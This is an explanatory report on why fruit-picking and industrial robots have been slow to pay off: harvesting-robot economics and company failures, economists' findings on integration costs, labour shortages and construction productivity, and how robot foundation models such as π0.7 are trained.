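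*A Strawberry Harvesting Tool with Minimal Footprint* (2025) reports that people can pick a strawberry in as little as 1.2 seconds, though for no more than four hours, while its own prototype needs 5.56 seconds. In 2019, a robot on a strawberry farm took 7.5 seconds and succeeded 53.6% of the time, failing mostly where berries grew in clusters (FreshPlaza, *Robotic strawberry harvesting*). At a farm in Essex in October 2026, robots helped protect the plants but still could not pick as fast as people (Dorn (2026), in *Why Agricultural Robots Struggle to Pick Strawberries*).

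Newer learning methods do not remove the difficulty by themselves. *HarvestPoint-ACT* (2026) tested four robot controllers that learn from demonstrations on a mock-up with artificial fruit. One was a small vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns camera images and an instruction into movements. All four reached the chosen fruit in 76–84% of attempts, but none ever got it into the bin. A fifth controller, which was given the fruit to pick and a point to aim for, succeeded 88% of the time and took 21.5 seconds per pick. The test used only four arrangements of fruit, so the percentages are rough.

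### What a bruise costs

In Charlton and colleagues' budget, a bin of fresh-market Gala apples sells for $481 and a bin of rejects for $64.75. After accounting for the packing fees saved on rejects, the grower loses about 12 cents on each spoiled apple. Picking an apple by hand costs about 1.3 cents in wages, so if a robot spoils one apple in nine that a person would have picked cleanly, the grower loses about as much as it would cost to pick all nine by hand.

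Charlton and colleagues calculated the most that a grower with 40.5 acres could pay for a robot without losing money. They assumed that the robot has nine arms that each pick an apple every five seconds, that one operator runs two robots, and that workers pick the 40% of the fruit that the robot leaves behind.

| Extra share of apples that the robot spoils | Break-even price of the robot |
| --- | --- |
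| 1 percentage point | $224,317 |
| 2.5 points | $169,841 |
| 5 points | $79,046 |
| 7.5 points | −$11,749 |

At 7.5 points, even a free robot loses money, whether it picks 50% or 80% of the fruit. In the main calculation, a free robot also lost money on Honeycrisp apples, which sell for more and bruise more easily.

A missed apple costs much less, since a worker can still pick it. With kiwifruit, the danger is that the robot drops the fruit. A New Zealand robot picked 56% of the fruit successfully in its 2018 trials, against a goal of 80% (*Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025)). Even 80% would not have paid, because a kiwifruit harvester has to pick at least 95% of green fruit and 97% of gold successfully to break even, according to calculations in a University of Waikato thesis (Ting, 2018). Ting attributes this to the high value of the fruit, with a "fruit value ratio"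 of 16 for green and 30 for gold. If that means the value of the fruit relative to the cost of picking it, losing one green fruit in 16, or one gold fruit in 30, wipes out everything the robot could save.

### Orchards that suit robots

Growers have changed the shape and spacing of their apple trees. A traditional tree is wide and bushy, with fruit deep inside. In a "fruiting wall", dwarf trees grow close together along trellis wires, and workers prune them to about two feet deep and no more than 12 feet high. American orchards had about 200 trees per acre in the 1980s and now often have more than 1,000 (MetLife's *Ripe for change*).

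Growing trees flat makes the fruit easier to see and also allows a simpler robot. Amir Degani, an engineer who advised the Israeli firm FFRobotics, told ASME in 2018 that picking from a natural tree takes an arm with six or seven joints, which is too expensive, while a simpler tree needs only three. Abundant Robotics, a Californian company, found that picking from a canopy 20 inches deep cost twice as much as picking from one 10 inches deep. It also asked growers to prune differently so that its arm could reach straight in for the fruit (Fruit Growers News (2018)).

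Most of this spending was for reasons other than robots. Flat trees also make work easier for people, and V-shaped rows of Fuji apples can yield about 20% more fruit. The V shape is worse for robots than a vertical wall, because some of the fruit grows on the back. Fruiting walls also need more labour for training and pruning, according to Choices Magazine. Charlton and colleagues left any extra cost of preparing an orchard for robots out of their break-even prices, so a grower who had to replant could afford to pay less than the table suggests.

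Strawberry growers can also help the robots by raising plants on table-tops, where the berries hang clear of the leaves. In an ordinary field the leaves often cover the berries, so engineers at Washington State University built a robot that blows the leaves aside with a puff of air (Washington State University's *Automating the harvest*). Growers can plant varieties that suit the machines as well. In 2021 advanced.farm, another Californian robot company, began evaluating new strawberries with the breeding programme at UC Davis, the university that had bred the tomato for machine harvesting.

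### A few hundred hours a year

A robot that only picks fruit is idle for most of the year. Charlton and colleagues assume a 900-hour season (90 days at ten hours a day), and the robot would need only about 630 hours to pick their 40.5 acres. The table shows how this affects a machine that costs $60,000 a year to own, regardless of the work it does.

| Work | Hours a year | Cost of ownership per hour |
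| --- | --- | --- |
| Pears, three weeks at 20 hours a day | 420 | $143 |
| Apples, 90 days at ten hours a day | 900 | $67 |
| One long shift on most working days | 1,500 | $40 |
| 20 hours a day all year | 7,300 | $8 |

*Economische validatie en innovatieadoptie multifunctionele robot*, a Dutch project at Wageningen University & Research, estimates that one robot arm could pick 1.2 hectares of pears in the three-week season. The robot and arm would cost €150,000, or about €36 per hour of picking over ten years, compared with €26 for a worker. The project therefore assigns only 20% of the robot's cost to pears and the rest to other jobs. Even so, robot picking would cost 14 cents a kilo before supervision, compared with 10 cents by hand.

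A robot can partly make up for slow picking by working longer days. The strawberry tool's developers argue that a robot taking six seconds a berry for 20 hours matches a person taking 1.2 seconds a berry for four hours, because both pick 12,000 berries. This assumes that the person picks nothing for the rest of the day. Longer days also don't help in the weeks when there are no berries.

If one apple robot could cover twice the acreage, its break-even price would rise from $79,046 to $181,479. To find more work for their robots, Abundant took a machine to New Zealand, where the apple harvest runs from February to May (Capital Press' *Robotic breakthrough*), and Avi Kahani, who runs Fresh Fruit Robotics, planned to add pruning and blossom thinning by swapping the tools on the arms. Both ideas spread the purchase price over more hours, but the first adds shipping and the second requires the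 robot to do other difficult jobs.

### What happened to the picking companies

Abundant Robotics started in 2016 as an offshoot of the research institute SRI International and raised $20 million. Its robot sucked apples off the tree through a vacuum tube, and Capital Press called its harvest in New Zealand the world's first commercial robotic apple harvest. The company shut down in mid-2021. "The simple reason was we ran out of money," co-founder Curt Salisbury told growers that December (Good Fruit Grower, *Abundant founder details successes and failure at hort show*). He also said the problem was "much harder than we thought at the outset" (Good Fruit Grower, *Business and bots*). A liquidation memo obtained by Crowe (2021, *Abundant Robotics shuts down fruit harvesting business*) attributed the closure to a lack of "market traction".

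Abundant's prototype took 66 minutes to fill a bin, which is faster than one person. The difficulty was price, because the investors wanted Abundant to charge $20 a bin and keep half as margin, which left $10 to cover the picking. At its target speed of a bin every 50 minutes, that came to $12 an hour for the machine, its upkeep and its attendant. Charlton and colleagues put an operator at about $26 an hour, so even if the machine had been free and had hit its target, one person would have had to look after at least three. Salisbury said that Abundant still hadn't solved reliability in the field when the money ran out, which makes it hard to imagine one person managing that many.

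Abundant chose the low price to win customers quickly. By Charlton and colleagues' figures, picking a bin by hand costs about $28 in wages. If Abundant had charged that much and reached its target speed, each machine would have earned $34 an hour, enough to pay a full-time operator and leave $8 for all other costs.

Abundant's harvester went to advanced.farm, which already had a strawberry robot. By its third season in Washington, advanced.farm was running two apple machines with eight orchard companies and aimed for commercial adoption by 2027 (Courtney, in Good Fruit Grower). It closed in early 2025. Its chief executive, Kyle Cobb, said it was "unable to get the funding to keep going" and estimated that it needed another $5 million to $10 million over two seasons (*Citing funding shortfall, advanced.farm shuts down work on apple harvester*, in Good Fruit Grower).

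Growers could not provide this funding. MetLife estimates that they lost between $4,000 and nearly $20,000 an acre in 2025, depending on the variety and including opportunity costs. In December 2025 Washington's growers' research commission approved $564,371 for six technology projects, including one apple robot (Beuhler and Hanrahan (2026), in *2026 WA Tree Fruit Research Commission Grant Awards for Technology*). The total is about a tenth of the lower end of Cobb's estimate.

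Members of the commission, which had helped fund advanced.farm, said the company had been close to a product. But its six-arm prototype picked between 40% and 90% of the fruit, depending on how uniformly growers had trained the trees, so a buyer with uneven trees would still have needed people to pick much of it.

The machinery maker CNH Industrial bought advanced.farm's assets. Tortuga AgTech, which had moved from strawberries to table grapes, was also sold after failing to raise more money, according to Western Growers' *2025* (2026). The trade association blames a mismatch between venture capital and a business with long development cycles and thin margins.

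Development continues, mostly in research projects. In the Netherlands, an apple-picking robot from Munckhof worked faster in the 2025 harvest than the year before but still cost more than human pickers (Tummers, 2026, in *Evaluation Report*). NXTGEN Hightech (2026), the programme behind the tests, says the robot is improving steadily but slowly and still damages many stems.

GRoW, a tomato-picking robot that MetoMotion and Ridder developed for greenhouses, looks closer to a product. Greenhouse plants stand in regular rows, and the crop lasts much longer than an apple harvest. In a 2025 test at a commercial grower, the robot picked at best about 90% of the trusses that met preset criteria. Its success depended heavily on crop structure, and an operator had to supervise the robot (Hemming, Bijlaard and colleagues (2025), in *NPPL-R validatieonderzoek GRoW tomaten-oogstrobot*).

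The companies that have more clearly survived make machines that treat crops without touching the fruit. TRIC Robotics uses ultraviolet light to control mites and mildew in strawberry fields, and Saga Robotics planned in early 2026 to expand its use of similar machines on British strawberries and in Californian vineyards. John Deere took full ownership of GUSS, which makes driverless orchard sprayers, in 2025.

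### Weeding machines

John Deere's See & Spray is a system of cameras and computers on the boom of a crop sprayer. As the driver crosses the field, the cameras photograph the ground just ahead of the nozzles. A neural network tells weeds from crop plants, and the computer opens only the nozzles about to pass over a weed, whereas an ordinary sprayer treats the whole field. If weeds turn up in 30% of the patches, See & Spray saves about 70% of the herbicide, but on a very weedy field it saves little. According to Deere, its customers saved an average of 59% in 2024.

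Carbon Robotics' LaserWeeder kills weeds with lasers instead of herbicide. A tractor pulls it slowly over the rows while cameras underneath identify each weed and locate the point it grows from, which a laser then burns. Growers use it mainly on vegetables such as lettuce, onions and carrots, which crews with hoes often weed by hand, so it saves labour rather than chemicals.

Both machines have to find and identify a plant, as a picking robot does, but they skip the hard steps of grasping, detaching and carrying. A leaf in the way of a spray nozzle does not matter much.

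Mistakes by weeding robots also do less damage than mistakes by fruit-picking robots. A missed weed takes some water and light from its neighbours and may drop seed for the following year, but this loses only a small part of the yield around it, and the farmer can kill the weed on the next pass. A bruised apple permanently loses most of its value. See & Spray can be set to spray when in doubt, because spraying a patch with no weeds only wastes a little herbicide, as an ordinary sprayer does over the whole field. The LaserWeeder has to be more selective, since a wrong shot kills a crop plant.

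Neither machine needs an extra attendant, and nor does satellite steering. A farmer also weeds the same field several times a season and can use a sprayer on other crops.

These advantages do not guarantee a profitable company. FarmWise, a Californian firm whose Vulcan machine hoes weeds with camera-guided blades, began winding down in 2025 after it struggled to raise money. Its chief executive, Tjarko Leifer, cited "macro economics" and the effect on farmers' decisions (Marston, in *Ag Robotic Machinery Company FarmWise to "Wind Down" Its Operations*). Taylor Farms, a large producer of salads and vegetables, bought the assets. Deere could add its cameras to sprayers it already made, sold and repaired, while FarmWise had to set up manufacturing, sales and repair for a single machine.

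## Integration costs, wages and robot adoption: what economists found

The companies that built fruit-picking robots mostly ran out of money before their machines worked well enough. Factories have been able to buy fast, reliable robot arms for decades, but most still don't own one. Economists have looked for the reasons using interviews with managers and surveys of hundreds of thousands of firms. They have also studied what employers do when workers become scarce, which bears on the common forecast that ageing societies will automate out of necessity.

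### What an installed robot costs

A robot arm comes without a hand or a program. To put it to work, a firm pays for five things:

- The machine itself.
- Tooling, meaning grippers, clamps, conveyors and often cameras.
- Engineering. Somebody designs the workstation, programs the robot, connects it to the rest of the line and tests it.
- Safety, such as fences, sensors and a risk assessment.
- Lost production, while the line stands still for the installers and then runs below full speed.

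Nobody seems to have published shares for all five from a proper sample of installations. The available estimates mostly compare the cost of the robot with the cost of everything else. Manufacturers told Berger, Sanneman and colleagues (2020), in *Manufacturing in America*, that the purchase price is only about a quarter of the total. The industry association, the International Federation of Robotics, has long put the value of complete robot systems at about three times that of the robots alone. Acemoglu, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Automation and the Workforce*, write that integration can add up to four times the cost of the equipment, citing Leigh and Kraft. But a pre-publication copy of Leigh and Kraft's *Emerging Robotic Regions* gives a range of 40% to 150%, taken from a 2012 publication.

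| Estimate | Robot's share of the installed cost | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leigh and Kraft | 40–71% | Older estimate of installing and programming |
| International Federation of Robotics | About 33% | Industry rule of thumb |
| Berger and colleagues | About 25% | Interviews with manufacturers |
| Acemoglu and colleagues | As little as 20% | Citation of Leigh and Kraft |

Leigh and Kraft's range may leave out tooling, which would explain why the robot's share looks so large. If Acemoglu and colleagues meant that the whole installation costs four times as much as the robot, their figure would match the one from the interviews. For an ordinary factory robot, a quarter to a third of the total installed cost is a reasonable working figure for the robot itself. Lost production is the hardest cost to find in any estimate because no supplier bills for it.

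Integration costs also recur. For *The State of Industrial Robotics*, Sanneman, Fourie and Shah (2020) interviewed robot makers, integrators (firms that design and install robot systems for others), manufacturers and research institutes in Germany, France and Italy. One large integrator told them that robots had become inexpensive but integration had not. Robot makers use different programming interfaces and communication protocols, so even a small change to a line can mean calling the integrator back. Large manufacturers also often have to connect new robots to equipment that is 15 to 20 years old.

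The hypothetical robot from the first section cost $100,000 plus $200,000 for integration, and over five years it had to handle 90 units an hour to break even with a worker. If the product changes after two years and the firm can reuse only the arm, integration costs $100,000 a year instead of $40,000, which raises the break-even speed to 150 units an hour.

Small firms depend most on integrators. *Integrators and Robot Adoption* (Békés, Bonfiglioli and colleagues, 2025) used Hungarian tax records of sales between firms to identify the customers of 352 integrators. It found that 95% of the firms adopting robots did so through an integrator, and that these firms were smaller and less productive than those that imported robots directly. In the paper's model, an integrator lowers the fixed cost of automating, since the customer doesn't need its own robot engineers, but charges a margin on the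 equipment, so large firms do better buying direct. The number of buyers rose from 1,766 in 2015 to 3,216 in 2021. The method assumes that any firm buying from an integrator is buying robots, so some of those purchases may have been for other kinds of automation.

### How many firms use robots

Acemoglu and colleagues analysed a 2019 US Census Bureau survey that asked more than 300,000 firms about robots. In 2016–2018 only 2.0% of firms used robots, but these firms employed 15.7% of all workers. In manufacturing, 8.7% of firms used them, and these firms employed 45.1% of the sector's workers. Across all industries, 19.6% of firms used dedicated equipment, meaning machines that do one preset task. So most of the physical automation that businesses have bought can do fewer tasks than a robot arm.

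The shares of workers at firms with robots overstate how many people work near one, because they include the whole staff of a firm that has a single robot in one plant. A separate survey of individual plants gives a better idea. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *2018 Data Measures Automation in U.S. Businesses* (2020), over 30% of workers in transport equipment, primary metals, and plastics and rubber were in plants that had robots. These industries had some of the highest shares.

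Firms could tick any number of reasons that had held back their use of robots:

| Reason | Firms without robots | Firms with robots |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing held us back | 41% | 64% |
| Not applicable to this business | 50% | 8% |
| Too expensive | 7% | 17% |
| Lacked capital | 1% | 7% |
| Technology not mature | 1% | 4% |
| Lacked skilled people | 1% | 4% |
| Safety and security concerns | 0% | 3% |
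| Laws and regulations | 0% | 2% |

Both groups cited cost far more often than immature technology. But "not applicable" is an ambiguous answer. A law firm that chooses it has no physical work to automate, but a roofer might mean that no robot can do the job, or that one exists but would cost more than it saves. The 41% of non-users who reported no obstacle are just as hard to interpret, and many of them had probably never considered a robot. Firms that had tried robots were more likely to cite cost and immature technology as obstacles, which suggests that the non-users' answers understate both.

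Acemoglu and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which a firm pays a fixed cost for each task it automates. Automating is worthwhile if

(labour cost per unit − machine's running cost per unit) × units per year > yearly share of the fixed cost

Higher wages and higher production volume both increase the labor savings from a robot, but small firms have little volume. This is why adoption rises with firm size within the same industry, and why large firms can be the first to buy robots without needing better ones.

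Berger and colleagues saw the effect of production volume when they visited 44 manufacturers in Ohio, Massachusetts and Arizona between 2018 and 2020. Of these, 34 had fewer than 500 workers. The researchers had read forecasts of widespread use of robots and were surprised to find very few. One Ohio car-parts supplier had 105, and its workforce in the state had grown from 120 to 260. The other small and mid-sized firms had bought five robots between them in about five years. The sample was not random, since more than half of the companies had taken part in an earlier project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), but robots were too scarce for that to account for the result.

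Most of these firms made small batches of many different parts for customers in several industries. A maker of metal roofing parts "really wanted" a robot and had once almost won an order big enough to justify one. The firms that owned robots used each one for a single operation. One Arizona company had taken almost seven years to work out which operation its robot could do well, and its managers blamed their own hubris. Skills were also a barrier. In *The robot apocalypse is hard to find* (2021), a Reuters report reprinted in the Cyprus Mail, Ryan Kelly of the Association for Manufacturing Technology said that software was making robots easier to program but that there were not nearly enough people to do the work.

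A supplier to Tesla told Berger and colleagues that he would have bought a robot if he had known four years earlier how much Tesla would order. Carmakers rarely make commitments to their suppliers that far ahead, though they produce enough cars to automate heavily themselves, as Tesla tried to do with the Model 3.

### Tesla's Model 3 line

Tesla planned to build 5,000 Model 3 cars a week by the end of 2017. In the first quarter of 2018 it built 9,766, about 15% of what that rate would have produced. It first met its weekly target in the last week of June 2018.

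Carmakers have long automated welding and painting but mostly left final assembly to people, because it involves soft trim, cables and parts that have to go in at awkward angles. Tesla automated much more of final assembly and of the movement of parts to the line. In April 2018 Elon Musk, its chief executive, told CBS News that the company had built a "crazy, complex network of conveyor belts" that did not work, and had taken it out. The same week he wrote on Twitter that "humans are underrated" and that excessive automation had been a mistake.

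On a call with investors in May 2018, Musk described a robot that placed fibreglass mats on top of battery packs. Engineers spent months automating this step, but the robot kept failing because machines are bad at picking up fluff. Tesla then tested the cars with and without the mats, found no difference, and removed both the mats and the robot. In June the company put up an additional assembly line in a large tent, with simpler equipment and more manual work. This line built about a fifth of the Model 3s in the week Tesla finally reached its target.

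Tesla had money and good engineers, and a car factory is about as structured as a workplace can be. But one failed station on an assembly line can stop the others. If a line had 50 automated stations with no stock of unfinished cars between them, and each station worked 98% of the time, the line would run about 36% of the time. People at a station can usually improvise when a part is slightly out of place. Some of Tesla's production shortfall had other causes, including trouble with battery production at its Nevada plant, which also involved automated lines. Even so, lost production was probably the largest integration cost here, and an estimate based on the price of the robots could not have predicted it.

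### Does scarce labour bring robots?

The best natural experiment on this question comes from the bracero programme, which brought Mexican men to American farms on seasonal contracts from 1942 until the US government ended it in December 1964. The government hoped that ending the programme would improve pay and conditions for farm workers already in the country. Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2018) studied the effects in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*.

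Clemens and colleagues gathered state-level data on farm wages and employment, and measured how much each state had relied on braceros. States such as Texas and California lost many workers, while others had hired few or none. If scarcity had raised wages, pay should have risen faster in the states that lost the most workers, but the data showed no such difference. Noisy data can hide a real effect, but the working paper (Clemens et al., 2017) also reported a stronger test. The researchers calculated how much wages should have risen if growers had kept their methods and crops unchanged, and they could reject an effect of that size.

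Machines harvested a few per cent of California's processing tomatoes in 1964 and nearly all of them by 1968. Growers in the affected states produced less of the crops that had no good machine, such as asparagus and strawberries. Unauthorised migration also grew in the following years, and those migrants may have replaced some of the missing workers.

The tomato harvester was already on sale when the bracero programme ended, and the labour shortage led growers to buy it. The shortage also seems to have encouraged inventors. Shmuel San (2023), in *Labor Supply and Directed Technical Change*, found that patents rose sharply for the crops that had depended most on braceros. But strawberry growers are still waiting for a harvester 60 years after the programme ended.

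The best-known evidence on factories is *Demographics and Automation* (2022), by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. They measured ageing as the rise in the number of workers aged 56 and over relative to those aged 21 to 55, because middle-aged workers do most of the manual production work. Countries that aged faster installed more robots per worker, and ageing alone accounted for about a third of the variation between countries. Within the United States, areas that aged faster also had more firms installing robots. The effect was strongest in industries that relied on middle-aged workers and had many tasks robots could do.

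That last condition limits what the study can show about other trades. Germany, Japan and South Korea, which aged quickly, also have large car and electronics industries, where robots already worked well. Acemoglu and Restrepo controlled for the mix of industries, but almost all industrial robots are in manufacturing, so their data include very little about building sites or orchards. Sanneman and colleagues found a similar motive among European companies, some of which were looking for new ways to automate because many workers would soon retire. The companies still named integration cost as a main obstacle.

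Abundant labour can also slow automation. Ethan Lewis (2011), in *Immigration, Skill Mix, and Capital Skill Complementarity*, found that American plants adopted less automation in areas that received more low-skilled immigrants in the 1980s and 1990s. Acemoglu and colleagues found that companies using robots in 2016–2018 had already paid higher wages in 2015 than similar companies without them. High wages may have encouraged these firms to automate, but some had bought their robots before 2015, and automation can raise average pay by shifting work towards engineers and managers.

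Labour shortages speed up the adoption of machines that already work and probably help steer invention, but they do not reliably produce a machine where none exists. Japan's contractors had the sharpest labour shortage in their history around 1990 and still could not make their robots profitable. Australia's shortage of shearers has not brought a shearing robot to market. *Why the construction industry may be robot-proof*, in strategy+business, describes how American homebuilders complained of too few workers in the mid-2010s but kept building much as before.

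The wage effect is modest. For the invented robot, halving the integration cost lowers the break-even speed from 90 units an hour to 70. Wages would have to rise 36%, from $40 to about $55 an hour, to lower it as much.

### Why construction is different

Construction has the weakest productivity record of any large industry. Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson (2023), in *The Strange and Awful Path of Productivity in the U.S. Construction Sector*, found that value added per worker in American construction was about 40% lower in 2020 than in 1970, while productivity in the rest of the economy roughly doubled. If construction productivity had grown by 1% a year, they calculated, output per worker in the whole economy would now be about 10% higher.

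Other economists suspected that the statistics were wrong. To measure real output, statisticians divide spending on buildings by a price index. If the index treats a better-insulated house with more bathrooms as the same house at a higher price, it overstates inflation and understates output. Leo Sveikauskas and colleagues at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics built better indexes for several kinds of building and found rising productivity in some of them. Goolsbee and Syverson responded by counting physical units, and found that houses and square metres completed per worker had also been flat or falling for decades. Daniel Garcia and Raven Molloy of the Federal Reserve (2023) then estimated how much quality improvement the official figures for single-family homes miss. They found a bias, but construction still lagged well behind other industries after they corrected for it.

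The physical counts in strategy+business look equally poor. The United States built about as many homes in 2016 as in 1992, with 46% more construction workers. Japan, which had put the most effort into construction robots, built 31% fewer homes with nearly 20% fewer construction workers, so its homes per worker fell by about 14%. It still completed more homes per worker than the United States. Renovation complicates both comparisons, because it takes labour without adding to the count of new homes.

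The number of homes built per worker rose quickly after the Second World War, when some builders put up thousands of houses at once, but construction productivity failed to improve in the 50 years after 1970. In *Why Has Construction Productivity Stagnated?*, Leonardo D'Amico, Edward Glaeser and colleagues (2024) argue that local land-use rules made projects smaller. Small projects support only small firms, which have little reason to invest in better methods. In the data, smaller builders are less productive, and builders are particularly small in areas with stricter rules. D'Amico and colleagues estimate that American homebuilders would be about 60% more productive if homebuilding had the same distribution of firm sizes as manufacturing. This estimate relies on a guess that half of the link between size and productivity is causal.

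A robot, like any other fixed cost, is harder for a small firm to recover, and subcontracting makes this worse. A homebuilder hires separate firms for the foundation, frame, roof, plumbing and wiring, and each largely has to wait for the previous one. A single delay can upset the whole schedule, as Daniel Gross points out in the strategy+business essay. The firm that pays for a robot also gets only part of the benefit. A framing contractor who finishes two days early saves two days of wages, but the plumber may not be free to start early, and any rent from finishing the building sooner goes to the owner. A specialist can move its robot from site to site, as reinforcement contractors do.

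One-off projects add to integration costs. Most American homebuilding consists of renovations, single replacements and small groups of houses, with many choices of materials. Each new design is in effect a change of product, so if a robot needs new programming or fixtures for it, that cost recurs on each job.

Local building codes can slow new methods too. Sharon Oster and John Quigley (1977) studied when American towns began to permit several labour-saving housebuilding techniques, and found that adoption depended partly on the chief building official's education and the strength of the building unions. For robots, codes matter mainly where the machine needs a new kind of wall, as Hadrian X does. Goolsbee and Syverson did not find a single cause for the decline, but they found that states with more productive construction industries failed to gain market share. In most industries, better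 methods spread because more productive producers gain share.

### Which visual tasks were worth automating in 2024

Most forecasts of automation ask whether a machine could do a task. Maja Svanberg, Neil Thompson and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond AI Exposure*, asked whether an employer would save money by using one. They limited themselves to computer vision, meaning software that interprets images, because its costs were best understood. For each visual task they did the following:

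1. They asked people familiar with the work how accurate a system would have to be to replace a person's judgement.
2. They estimated the cost of adapting an existing vision model until it reached that accuracy, including engineers, labelled images, computing and upkeep.
3. They compared this cost with the pay that a firm spends on the task.

"Beyond AI Exposure", a 2024 study of computer vision, gives the example of a bakery whose five bakers each earn $48,000 a year and spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients by eye. A perfect system would save about $14,000 a year, far less than it would cost to build and run. Across the American economy outside farming, visual tasks made up about 1.6% of pay. Tasks that firms would profit from automating accounted for only 23% of that pay, or roughly 0.4% of the total. Even if costs halved every year, it would take until 2026 for half of the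 visual tasks to be worth automating.

The result assumes that each firm pays to adapt its own system, that the system does only one task, and that the only benefit is the wages saved, which leaves out better quality and longer hours. Svanberg and colleagues calculated that far more would be worth automating if one supplier spread the cost over many customers, and much of the market has since moved that way. General models can now inspect an image by following a written instruction, often with no labelled examples, and a bakery can pay for one per use. The 23% therefore reflects costs around 2023 and is not a current limit.

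The change is smaller for physical work. A model that spots a bad loaf does not remove it from the tray, and the gripper, the fence and the testing cost as much as before. Kube and colleagues checked 324 robot models against 149 requirements for industrial use. A language model made most of the individual judgements, and experts checked a sample. Even the best models met only a fraction of the requirements, and the researchers called for more work on cost-effective integration, among other areas.

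### Cost, market structure or technical limits

These studies can't be combined to give a percentage for each cause. Svanberg and colleagues attribute the other 77% to cost, but only after excluding tasks that no vision system could do. The Census answers also point to cost, since seven times as many non-users named price as named immature technology, but half of the non-users chose an answer that could mean either.

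For welding, painting and moving rigid parts, cost and volume explain most of the stalling. The robots common in large car plants are rare in small workshops, so the technology can't explain the difference. In homebuilding, small firms and small projects would have discouraged investment in almost any machine, even one that worked well. For soft or loose parts, technical limits are the first obstacle. Sanneman and colleagues found that robots were still far less capable than people at picking parts out of a bin, and Tesla's robot had the same trouble picking up fluff.

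Much of the cost firms report also comes from the robot's technical limits. A firm buys clamps and feeders because the robot can't handle a part that arrives at an odd angle, and it pays an engineer because the robot can't follow a spoken instruction. When the purchase price is only a quarter of the total cost, a robot that could do both would remove a large part of the remaining cost and make smaller orders worth automating, though the firm would still need enough work to keep it busy.

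## General-purpose robot models since 2022: how they work and what they make cheaper

An engineered robot program lists positions, the order in which the robot visits them, and rules for the deviations its engineers foresaw. Little of it carries over to another job, so a factory that changes its product may have to pay its integrator again.

A robot foundation model, a large model trained on varied data and meant to control many robots in many tasks, divides the cost differently. Its developer pays for the general training once. For a new job, the user records demonstrations of the task, usually made by a person steering the robot, and trains the model a little further on them, which is called fine-tuning. Sometimes a written instruction is enough. If this works well, the general training is like the breeding of Hanna's tomato, which one university paid for and every grower could use.

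*Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) traces the development of these models. RT-1, released by Google in December 2022, was trained on about 130,000 recorded episodes from 13 robots of one type. RT-2 followed in 2023 and was the first vision-language-action model (VLA). Google took a model that could answer questions about pictures and trained it to write robot movements as if they were words. The largest version had 55 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and chose a movement only one to three times a second. OpenVLA, released openly in 2024, outperformed a version of RT-2 that had seven times as many parameters. That October, the American company Physical Intelligence released π0, which could fold laundry with two arms. Its successor, π0.5, tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data, though it often made mistakes (Physical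 Intelligence, *π0.5*, 2025).

### How π0.7 turns pictures into movement

Physical Intelligence released π0.7 in April 2026, and Ai, Amin and colleagues, in *π0.7*, describe it in detail. When a robot runs on it, the following happens:

1. Up to four cameras send images, usually one from the front, one from each wrist and sometimes one from the rear. The model also gets a few images from the preceding seconds and the positions of the robot's joints.
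2. A planning model of the same design breaks the instruction into steps. "Clean the kitchen" might become "open the fridge door". A person can supply the steps instead.
3. An image generator can draw what the cameras should show once the step is done. The picture contains details that the words leave out, such as how the gripper should hold the door handle. The generator draws a new picture for each step, or after four seconds.
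4. A vision-language backbone with 4 billion parameters processes the images and text together. It comes from Google's Gemma 3 and had learned about objects and language from the web before Physical Intelligence trained it on robots.
5. A smaller part with 860 million parameters, the "action expert", uses the backbone's results to produce a "chunk" of 50 small movements. On most of the robots, this covers one second.
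6. The robot carries out 15 or 25 of the 50 movements and then switches to a fresh chunk. The model has computed the new chunk in the meantime, so the robot does not have to stop and wait.

The action expert produces its chunks by a method called flow matching, which Sa, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation*, set out mathematically. For two seven-jointed arms with grippers, a 50-step chunk is a block of 800 numbers. During training, the computer takes a recorded chunk x₁ and a block of random numbers x₀ of the same size, and blends them:

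x_τ = (1 − τ)x₀ + τx₁

where τ is a random number between 0 and 1. The network receives the blend and learns to predict x₁ − x₀, which is the direction from the random numbers to the real movement. When the robot is working, the network starts from random numbers alone and follows its own predictions until it has a usable movement. In π0.7 this takes five steps.

The random start is useful because most tasks can be done well in several ways. If half the people who recorded a task reached around the left of a cup and half around the right, a network that predicted the average movement would drive the gripper into the cup. With flow matching, some random starts lead to the left route and others to the right.

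### Learning from bad examples

The training objective of π0.7 is

max over θ of E_D [ log π_θ(a | o, C) ]

Here *a* is a recorded chunk of movement, *o* is what the cameras and joints registered just before it, and *C* is the prompt. θ stands for the model's parameters, and E_D for the average over the training data. Training adjusts the parameters so that the model gives the recorded movements the highest possible probability. (Flow matching optimises this only approximately.)

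A model trained this way copies the bad recordings along with the good ones. Suppose the robot fumbles in 30% of the recordings of a grasp. If the prompt contains only the instruction, the model does best on this objective by fumbling about 30% of the time. Developers have therefore usually thrown poor recordings away, which takes a lot of work and wastes data.

Physical Intelligence kept them and added three labels to the prompt. One gives the recording's length, which shows how fast the robot worked. People assign the other two, a quality score from 1 to 5 and a mark on stretches where the robot made a mistake. The model can then learn to associate fumbling with the mistake label, and the user can ask for movements without that label. When π0.7 runs, its prompt always specifies quality 5, no mistakes, and a speed that only the fastest 15% of recordings reached.

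The poor recordings still help because they show a wider range of situations, including those a robot gets into after something has gone wrong. Ai and colleagues tested the labels by training eight models to fold T-shirts and shorts, using the best 30%, 50%, 80% or all of the recordings, each with and without labels. Adding worse recordings kept improving the models trained with labels, but could make those trained without labels worse.

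### What π0.7 could do

The broadest test took place in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in the training data. It had 14 scenarios, each a sequence of three to six instructions, and π0.7 followed far more of the instructions correctly than π0.5 and π0.6 did. Ai and colleagues also gave π0.7 instructions that contradicted its training, such as putting the dishes in the rubbish and the rubbish in the dish bin. Earlier models tended to ignore such instructions and do what they had learned to do in that scene.

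The laundry test used a pair of UR5e arms, industrial arms that are longer and heavier than the small ones on which Physical Intelligence had recorded most of its folding. The training data contained no folding on UR5e arms, so the test was zero-shot. π0.7 folded the shirt successfully 80% of the time. It gripped the cloth from straight above, whereas operators of the smaller robots often tilted the gripper.

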